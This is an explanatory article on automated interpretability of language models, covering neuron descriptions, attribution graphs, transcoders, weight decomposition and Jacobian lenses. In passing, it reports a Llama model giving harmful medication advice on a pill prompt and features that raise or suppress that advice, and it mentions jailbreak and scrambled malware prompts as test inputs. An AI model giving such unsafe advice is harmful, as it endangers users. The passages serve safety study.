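Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, and a sparse autoencoder for one layer adds 32,768 features. These are too many to describe by hand, so researchers have language models do it. The same procedure works for neurons and learned features (both called "units" below) because each produces one number per token, and a reader can look for what the tokens with high numbers have in common.

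### Propose, simulate, score

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text, record the unit's activation on every token, and keep the passages where it is highest.
2. Show these passages and activations to a language model, the explainer, which proposes a short description, such as "names of rivers".
3. Give the description and some other passages to a second language model, the simulator. It doesn't see the real activations and has to predict them, token by token, from the description alone.
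4. Score how well the predictions match the real activations.

The usual score is the correlation between the predictions $s_t$ and the real activations $a_t$ over all tokens $t$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations and about 0 if they are unrelated.

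Detection is an alternative that takes less compute. A judge model reads the description and decides whether the unit fires anywhere in each passage. According to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, detection works with smaller and faster models, so researchers can test a description on much more text.

### Too broad and too narrow

Suppose a unit fires only on the word "stop" after a negation, as in "don't stop" or "won't stop". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It covers every real firing (perfect recall) but also predicts many that never happen (low precision). The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, with perfect precision but low recall.

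We can test both on twenty passages of fifty tokens each. The unit fires once in ten of them, six times after "don't" and four times after "won't". The other ten passages are either random text that doesn't contain "stop" or text that uses the word differently, as in "bus stop". If the judge and the simulator apply each description without mistakes, the results are:

| Description | Detection, against random text | Detection, against other uses of "stop" | Correlation, against other uses of "stop" |
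|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100% | 50% | 0.70 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 80% | 80% | 0.77 |
| "stop" after a negation | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The broad description scores higher than the narrow one against random text, but the narrow one scores higher on the harder passages. Correlation is also a lenient score, since the broad description still gets 0.70 when half of the firings it predicts are false. EleutherAI considers simulation scoring biased towards recall for this reason. In this example, the choice of passages matters even more than the choice of score, because the broad description would have a correlation of 1 against random text.

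### From image regions to GPT-2

The first free-text descriptions of neurons at scale were for image models. Earlier methods could only pick a label from a fixed list of concepts. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which represents a neuron by the regions of 15 images that excite it most. It then searches for the description $d$ that shares the most information with this set of regions $E$:

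$$\mathrm{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

The first term measures how likely a person is to describe these regions as $d$. The second measures how likely a person is to use $d$ for any neuron, so subtracting it penalises generic descriptions. In MIT CSAIL's *Demystifying machine-learning systems*, lead author Evan Hernandez explains that "dog" may be accurate for many neurons in an image classifier but uninformative for one that responds to the left side of German shepherds' ears.

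Suppose people would use "dog" for 20% of such sets of regions and for 5% of neurons in general, a ratio of 4. If they would use "ears of German shepherds" for 5% and 0.01%, the ratio is 500, so the specific description scores much higher. The full penalty produced awkward English because it also discouraged words like "the", so the team multiplied the second term by 0.2. With the same invented numbers, "dog" would then score slightly higher.

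MILAN learned both probabilities from human descriptions of about 20,000 units, with three people describing each unit. On one version of AlexNet, its descriptions scored 0.38 for similarity in meaning to human ones, compared with 0.24 for the better of two earlier methods. It could describe conditions that no list of objects includes, such as grass near animals. But it also mislabeled brass instruments as noodle dishes and sometimes produced vague phrases like "similar color patterns". Agreement with people is a limited test because they, like MILAN, were shown only the regions that strongly activated a unit, so neither set of descriptions could account for what else the unit responded to.

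A year later, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* applied the propose-simulate-score loop to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, with GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the details in *Automated Interpretability*. The team ran the model on 50,000 text samples and generated each neuron's description from the 20 that activated it most. Only a little over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had a description that scored at least 0.8. In one layer, the average score was 0.147, even though the test passages included those that activated the neuron most. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models, and better explainers raised them only slowly.

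A low score may mean that the description is wrong, that the simulator applies it badly, or that the neuron has no short description. The team found some evidence for the last of these by searching the same layer for directions that were easy to explain, which raised the average score from 0.147 to 0.718 with the same explainer and simulator. But the search adjusted each direction to raise its score, so this doesn't show that the network itself uses those directions. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) points out that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the description.

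### Putting the predictions back into the network

Correlation treats every token alike, whether or not the neuron's activation there affects the output. OpenAI's team therefore regarded a different test as the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions while the network runs, and compares the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones. The score is

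$$1 - \frac{\text{change in output with predicted activations}}{\text{change in output with the neuron's average activation}}$$

The score is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than a constant. The test took too much computation to run on every neuron, so the team mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the published GPT-2 descriptions by checking whether a neuron fired on all and only the texts its description covered, and whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled the concept described. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons had little or no effect. The study also questions whether ordinary language is precise enough to describe neurons, and suggests that a programming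 language might work better. Atkinson and Feucht note that many of the best-scoring descriptions are extremely vague.

### Functions with a known description

None of these tests can compare a description with the right answer, because nobody knows the right answer for a real neuron. In 2023, Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues published *FIND*, a benchmark that uses functions they wrote in place of neurons. Some functions operate on numbers and others on text. One, for example, responds to words for ground transport but not air or sea travel. A labelling method can query the function but can't see its definition, and the benchmark compares the method's description with the true one.

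They also tested a new kind of labeller, a language model agent that chooses its own inputs. After seeing a strong response to "car", it might try "plane" and "boat" to find out whether the function responds to vehicles in general. An agent would also expose the broad description in the "stop" example, because it can try "bus stop" even if that phrase isn't among the strongest passages. The agents did better than earlier methods but still failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. They usually got the overall behaviour right but missed local exceptions, such as a small range of numbers where a function follows a different rule.

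Description methods work better on simpler functions. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called SASC, which recovered 88% of the true descriptions when each function measured how close a text was to one phrase, such as "contains sarcasm". It recovered about 67% when noise was added or it had less text to draw on. They suspect that both figures are somewhat high, because the phrases and the reference text came from the same dataset. They also report on MAIA, an agent for vision models that can generate and edit images to test its hypotheses. On artificial neurons with known labels, human judges clearly preferred its descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to those written by people.

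These benchmarks can reveal a method's mistakes, but a method that does well on them may still fail on a real network. This is because the benchmark functions were written to have a correct description, and a trained neuron may not have one that fits in a sentence.

### Descriptions written by research agents

By late 2026, agents were doing this work on much larger language models. Tigges and colleagues had agents experiment on and describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then tested the descriptions with three methods that fail under different conditions.

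In the first test, detection, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternatives were random text, which rules out descriptions that have nothing to do with the neuron. But as the "stop" example shows, random text is an easy contrast, because it rarely resembles the passages that make a given neuron fire. A description like "chemistry" would do well even if the neuron responded only to acids. A harder test would use passages about other areas of chemistry as the alternatives.

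A judge with 95% accuracy is also of limited use for searching ordinary text if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages in which it fires and 5% of those in which it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

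The second test, simulation, worked much like OpenAI's gold standard. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions, and replacing its activations with simulated ones repairs part of that damage. The simulations achieved 73% of the maximum possible repair, which can be less than the total damage. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be repaired, a score of 73% would mean a repair of about 0.006. This is stronger evidence than detection because the simulated activations have to be right on the tokens where the neuron matters to the model. However, the result applies to strong activations, which are easier to describe, and Tigges and colleagues report that descriptions become less precise as activations get weaker. The score also can't be compared directly with the GPT-2 correlations because they measure different things.

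In the third test, a model used the description to write new text that would excite the neuron. This text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions capture something that drives the neurons and don't just summarise the passages the agents saw. However, a narrow description can pass this test. Someone told only about "don't stop" could write text that excites the unit in our example very strongly, without knowing that "won't stop" also works. Similarly, a description could pass while covering only one of a neuron's two jobs. Detection would catch this omission if the test passages included the missing job often enough.

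All three results also depend on the texts used. testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents the study drew on, and proposes trying the descriptions on jailbreak attempts, random strings of words, system prompts, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. In the same post, testingthewaters suggests checking whether a description helps predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone, which is a useful baseline. The description "questions about cooking" might predict a neuron's activity almost perfectly and still add nothing for someone who can see that the question is about cooking.

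### When a unit fires and what it does

The descriptions so far cover the text that makes a unit fire. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that this leaves out the unit's effects. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. The description "fires on full stops" would predict the neuron's activity equally well in either case.

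Shone and Dunlap found a "John" neuron in Llama that fires for both a password-cracking program and a Gospel. Its automatic description leaves out the name, so a reader might conclude that the neuron has no single function, although it makes the same contribution in both cases.

Even the simulation test of Tigges and colleagues could not reveal this kind of omission. When researchers replace a neuron's activation $a$ with a predicted value $\hat{a}$, the network still multiplies it by the neuron's real output vector $w$:

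$$a\,w \;\rightarrow\; \hat{a}\,w$$

The network produces the neuron's effect, so the description only has to predict when the neuron activates and how strongly. A description that predicted the "John" neuron's activations well would restore the model's preference for "John" even if it didn't contain the name.

An output-side description starts from $w$ instead. The simplest method multiplies $w$ by the matrix that converts the residual stream into token scores, and lists the tokens whose scores rise the most. This requires only one matrix multiplication and no example texts, but it ignores the sign of the activation. The "John" neuron has a gate that opens only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds a positive multiple of $-w$, and the tokens that $w$ promotes would give the neuron's effect backwards. Raising or lowering the activation within its normal range and observing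 which tokens become more likely avoids this mistake.

Researchers can also describe attention heads, using either prompts or the heads' weights. Feldhus and Kopf report on a method that starts with a neuron that predicts a particular token, such as "go". Researchers collect prompts that activate the neuron, find the attention heads responsible, and use a language model to describe what the prompts have in common. The language model described one head as active when the prompt contains "come and go". Another method uses only a head's weights to work out which tokens it maps to which others. It can show, for example, that a head maps countries to their capitals.

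A description of only a neuron's inputs or only its outputs is incomplete. "Promotes 'John'" doesn't specify when the neuron does so, and a list of the texts that excite it doesn't explain why it matters. For practical work, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons using both the passages that activated them most strongly and their output vectors. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained ones.

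A description can correctly state what activates a unit and what the unit affects, yet still overstate how much the unit matters. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small and looked for features that respond to particular names, in sentences where the model has to predict who receives an object. The features were very selective, and removing one weakened the model's preference for the corresponding name. But with fifteen removed at once, the model still chose the right name in 98% of prompts. The more selective features also tended to have less influence, with a correlation of −0.56. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features fired as before but affected the answer much less. The experiment covers one small model and sixteen names, so the correlation may not hold elsewhere, but it does show that a clear label and a reliable firing pattern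 are poor evidence that the model depends on a unit.

A unit's effect also depends on its position in the network. The "John" neuron is in one of the last layers of Llama, where a vector translates fairly directly into words. A neuron in an early layer acts mostly through later neurons and attention heads, and the words its vector promotes may have little to do with its role. To distinguish a neuron that counts sentences from one that prepares a capital letter, a researcher has to find out which later components use the neuron's output.

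## How is a computation across many components summarised?

An attribution graph maps how neurons or features affect one another, and the output, on one prompt. Its nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens, and each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that most later work builds on, and Lindsey and colleagues used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a large part of the method is deciding what to leave out.

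### Replacing the feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function to a mixture of signals from the residual stream, which makes it hard to divide the layer's output among the features that went into it. A transcoder avoids this problem by using a second network, trained to predict the layer's output from the same input through a few active features. Each feature adds a fixed vector in proportion to its strength, so its contribution to later features is easier to calculate.

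Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders. A feature in one of these reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ the strengths of the features there, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ the predicted output of the feed-forward layer, then

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

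JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training penalises reconstruction errors and feature activity, as it does for a sparse autoencoder.

This step already loses some detail. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. The largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer research model had an error of 11.5%.

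Features that write to many layers make the graph shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary single-layer transcoders produced a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. In the longer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model also works this way.

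### From a replacement model to a graph

Replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model. For the 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Reconstruction errors can also compound from layer to layer.

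The team therefore builds a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, calculate the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and add these errors back as constants. In the graph, they become error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. The team also freezes the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the divisors that keep the residual stream at a standard scale. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's output exactly, but because it was built to do so, the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

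With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is its effect per unit of strength, added up over all routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose a Texas feature receives 2.0 from a Dallas feature, 0.7 from a "state" feature and −0.3 from an error node. Its total input is 2.4, and if this is above the threshold, it is also the feature's strength.

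Freezing the attention patterns discards the reasons a head attended to one token and not another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show how the model found the word that had followed "Aunt" before. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II traces the answer "B" to the "B" beside 1945, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this gap made their graphs essentially useless.

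A graph that shows only active features also omits features whose inactivity matters. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Without the suppressed features, the graph cannot explain why the model attempted an answer.

### Pruning and grouping

The next step removes nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, counting indirect influence as well. The team takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence over paths of every length is

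$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

In the example above, the Dallas feature supplies two thirds of the Texas feature's input. Suppose the Texas feature supplies half of the input to the output "Austin", and the Dallas feature supplies another tenth directly. The Dallas feature's influence on "Austin" is then $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{10}$, or about 0.43.

With the default settings, pruning leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and the graph accounts for about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers can choose a different cutoff. Ameisen and colleagues published four versions of the graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the 18-layer model continues with "SG". The completeness score in the table measures how much of the nodes' input comes from non-error nodes still in the graph, giving more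 weight to influential nodes.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group related nodes into "supernodes" by hand. For example, when the model completes the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for this task, so the researchers treat the three features as one node. The summary then omits the differences between them, which might matter on another prompt.

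The published diagrams are even simpler because they also omit necessary but unsurprising parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these final diagrams explain. The completeness scores therefore apply to the pruned graphs, not to the diagrams most readers see.

### From Dallas to Austin

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it might first identify the state, or it might have memorised the answer. In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues made, Dallas features activate Texas features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capital cities. The Texas and "say a capital" features both lead to features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the Austin features,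 so the graph contains a direct route as well as the two-step route through Texas.

The researchers then suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

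The most specific test changed the intermediate step. The researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt to find the model's California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the shortcut from Dallas alone had determined the answer, it would still have been "Austin". The shortcut may still contribute in a normal run, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two routes coexist.

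### What an intervention can confirm

Without such tests, the graph is only a hypothesis, because the replacement model could reach "Austin" by different steps from the original model. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the labels or groups to fit the results.

Some successful interventions, however, provide almost no support for the graph. The team changes a feature's contribution to the feed-forward outputs up to a chosen layer, holds those outputs fixed, and runs the original model from there with its attention patterns frozen. The feature's direct effect on another feature within that range nearly always agrees with the graph, because it depends on the same weights as the edge. Effects after the chosen layer are more informative. For example, suppressing the Dallas features may weaken the Texas features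 almost automatically, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the model will then name another state's capital.

The graphs also predict the direction of an effect better than its size. Setting features to zero often had too little effect to change an answer, so the researchers set them to a negative multiple of their normal strength. They also usually reported results for the layer where an intervention worked best. In their addition experiments, the predictions were sometimes only roughly right. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. Suppressing the features for the 9 should likewise have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

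Across 20 prompts, the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablating the first feature in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared their responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Claims about long chains of features therefore need more testing than claims about neighbouring features.

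Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is subjective, and the published examples were selected from the successes. Error nodes caused some of the failures. When a prompt used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

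### Does the graph describe the wrong model?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the graph primarily explains the replacement model, which they compare to a model organism in biology. Researchers study a model organism in place of another organism, assuming the two are similar. If two mechanisms produce the same outputs in every test, those tests cannot show which one the original model uses. A cross-layer transcoder learns to match the output of every feed-forward layer rather than the model's final answer. Ameisen and colleagues hope this makes a different mechanism less likely, but they acknowledge that even a perfect match on the training data would not guarantee the same mechanism.

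The reply is that the researchers measured the effects in the original model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered "Sacramento". A graph that misdescribed the model's computation would tend to predict effects that don't occur. Šekrst and Geld accept this and treat the Dallas experiment as the best available standard, but they argue that it only reduces the problem, because the features still belong to the transcoder.

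The swap to "Sacramento" shows that the model's answer depends on a state that the California features can change. The original model's computation may still not divide into the same parts, and another transcoder might produce a different graph.

### Graphs made of neurons

One way to avoid a learned substitute is to use the network's own neurons as nodes. Tigges and colleagues also give avoiding a substitute as a reason to study neurons. Using neurons requires no transcoder training, which Ameisen and colleagues put at roughly 210 hours on one H100 chip for a model with two billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with nine billion.

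Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features, but their comparison kept only neurons above an activation threshold. Arora and colleagues point out that this comparison did not test applying the same gradient-based tracing directly to neurons. When they did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons that contributed heavily. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, which matched the groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

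Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the two Texas neurons made it name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. These results are very similar to the earlier study's, even though the model and units differ, which is good evidence for the two-step route. But the summary leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers knew from the earlier study which groups to look for.

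Neuron graphs have no error nodes, but their edges are approximations because RelP holds the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts of the model fixed. These graphs therefore also need intervention tests, and they don't show why a head attends to a particular token.

### Automatic grouping

Grouping and interpreting the nodes of one graph by hand usually takes one to two hours. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for public models, which made it easier to work on automating this step. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, then published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the graphs.

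Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons by their causes and effects. For each neuron, they calculate how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely output. If $p$ is the similarity of two neurons' inputs and $q$ the similarity of their outputs, the combined score on a prompt is

$$\frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

with negative similarities set to zero. Two neurons with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 score only 0.18, although the ordinary average is 0.5, so a high score requires both similar causes and similar effects. The method averages these scores over prompts and sorts the neurons into a number of groups that the researcher chooses. Language models then describe each group.

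On the Dallas question, the method recovered meaningful groups without human help. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing a group for the first token of capital cities made "Texas" the top answer.

The team also studied a prompt in which a hurried user asks about five leftover pills. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of its responses to this prompt. The table shows how the rate changed when the researchers set the activations in a group to zero or doubled them.

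| Automatic label | Harmful advice, group set to zero | Harmful advice, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first group behaved as its label suggests. But removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled it, the opposite of what those labels suggest. The method found groups that affect the behaviour, but its labels did not reliably indicate the direction of the effect.

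Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried the simpler approach of asking GPT-5 mini to group the features, given a description of each one, the prompt and the most likely next tokens. On 100 questions about capitals, the model found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. It missed the relevant features in two others, and the remaining graph contained none. Suppressing the groups it found lowered the probability of the correct answer, so the groups were not just guesses based on the prompt.

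Annotation cost about five cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features. Patel and colleagues could therefore annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences and have another language model select ten for human review, two of which were interesting. In one, features related to rivers were active before the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork of the Flathead River", although the prompt did not mention water. This suggests that the model had represented the river before it produced "Fork".

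Automatically generated groups were at least as easy to interpret as human-made ones on 15 reference graphs. The scores measured only whether a language model could match a group's description to its features and texts, so they don't establish that the groups divide the computation correctly. The procedure also ignores the graph's edges and each feature's position, and its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of arithmetic. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) includes a useful control for such methods, which checks that the grouping itself matters by comparing interventions on labelled groups with those on equally influential features chosen without regard to their labels.

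### Beyond a single prompt

When annotating a graph takes less work, researchers can study more graphs, but each graph still covers one prompt. Combining graphs is difficult because different features can serve similar functions on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

The researchers also examined the fixed weights between transcoder features, which are the same for every prompt but include many connections that the model never uses. They could interpret the weights once they considered only features active on two-digit addition. They found that features for pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, fed into features for numbers ending in 5. But addition is an unusually favourable case, because the researchers could check all 10,000 possible problems.

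### Decomposing the weights

Another line of research divides the original network's weights into parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looked for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, explained that this method required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for practical use, and introduced a more scalable version. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

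They write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

When the matrix receives an activation $x$, each piece contributes $u_c (v_c \cdot x)$, a vector along $u_c$ whose size is proportional to how much of $x$ lies along $v_c$. If $x$ has no component along $v_c$, the piece contributes nothing and can be left out for that input. An additional term holds the difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces.

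Deciding which pieces an input needs is harder when several are active. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5. Removing both has no effect, so a test that removes them together would label both unnecessary. But removing either one alone changes the number by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train the decomposition against an adversary, which searches for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unnecessary pieces, in whole or in part. In the Alignment Forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they report that this step seemed important for identifying the nodes that really affected the output. They think this casts some doubt on the faithfulness of other subnetworks.

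The method also applies to attention layers, which transcoders leave unexplained. For example, two pieces together detect "it" followed by certain forms of verbs such as "to be". Pieces like these usually span several attention heads, so a researcher who studied one head at a time could miss them. The team used the pieces as nodes in attribution graphs to study how the model chooses gendered possessive pronouns and closes brackets. They also edited the weights by hand to change the model's predictions about emotions in a predictable way.

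Under standard training, the decomposition balanced accuracy against the number of active parts better than transcoders for the same model did. It also showed less feature splitting, and its parts were about as easy to interpret. The substitute-model objection is weaker here because the parts add up to the network's own weights and work with its own nonlinear functions.

The evidence so far comes from a model less than a hundredth the size of Llama-3.1-8B. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. The study's attribution graphs describe particular prompts, and combining them into an account of the whole model is a goal for later work.

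## How can a language model put an activation into words?

Attribution graphs describe a computation as a network of features or neurons, each of which needs its own label. Another approach is to translate a whole activation into words at once. Methods for this differ in how freely they can describe the activation. Lenses can only rank the tokens in the model's vocabulary. Question-answering decoders write free text, but only in answer to a question. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) write free text without needing a question.

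### The logit lens

In 2020, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist took the matrix that converts the final residual stream into token scores, $W_U$, and applied it to earlier layers as well. As the forum post *J-Lens* explains, this is possible because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the vector has the same number of dimensions throughout. For an activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, the logit lens computes

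$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

where norm is the rescaling that the model always applies before $W_U$. The result shows which tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

The method assumes that every layer represents information in the same coordinates as the final layer. This is roughly true near the end of the network, but in earlier layers the top tokens are often meaningless. A later method, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final output. But a correction trained to predict the final answer tends to skip the intermediate steps that a researcher wants to see.

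### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Shone and Dunlap used to read the output vectors of neurons. Each Jacobian describes how a small change to an activation alters the final residual stream at the same token and at later ones.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things: the words that the activation generally makes more likely, and how the model uses the activation in that particular context. To isolate the first, the researchers average over many contexts:

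$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{p,\; i \le j} \frac{\partial h_L^{(p,j)}}{\partial h_\ell^{(p,i)}}$$

Here $p$ is a prompt, $i$ is the token whose activation changes, $j$ is that token or any later one in $p$, and $L$ is the last layer. Averaging over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text produces one matrix per layer. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose residual stream has 3,584 numbers, each matrix would have about 12.8 million entries.

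Suppose moving an activation along some direction changes the score of "sport" by 2, 1 and 3 in three contexts, and the score of "the" by 4, −5 and 1. The average change is 2 for "sport" and 0 for "the", so the lens associates the direction with "sport", even though the largest changes in single contexts were to the score of "the".

To read an activation, we multiply it by $J_\ell$ before applying the model's usual last step:

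$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out $3^2 - 2$. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the top words in the earlier layers included "arithmetic" and "math". Later layers showed "nine" and then "seven", and the last few showed the next piece of the word the model was copying. None of the arithmetic appeared in the model's output.

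The lens reads only a small part of an activation. The researchers approximated activations as combinations of up to about 25 lens directions, and these never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. But that small part strongly influences what the model reports. The researchers asked Sonnet to think of an item from a category and name it, and tried to replace its choice with another item. Swapping only the part of each item's representation that the lens can read put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, about 93% of the variance, did so in 5%. This difference arises partly because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words. The lens could therefore miss a concept that affects the computation without making any particular word more likely.

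### What clustering changes in the J++ lens

The ordinary J-lens gives every token position equal weight, including positions with very noisy Jacobians. For the J++ lens, Ayonrinde and Lindsey first sort the activations at each layer into clusters and compute a separate average Jacobian, $J_{\ell,k}$, for each cluster $k$. They then add these up with learned weights:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_k w_k\, J_{\ell,k}$$

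If each weight equalled the cluster's share of the positions, the sum would be the ordinary average. In practice, the learned weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The result is still one matrix per layer, so the lens applies the same translation to every activation it reads at that layer.

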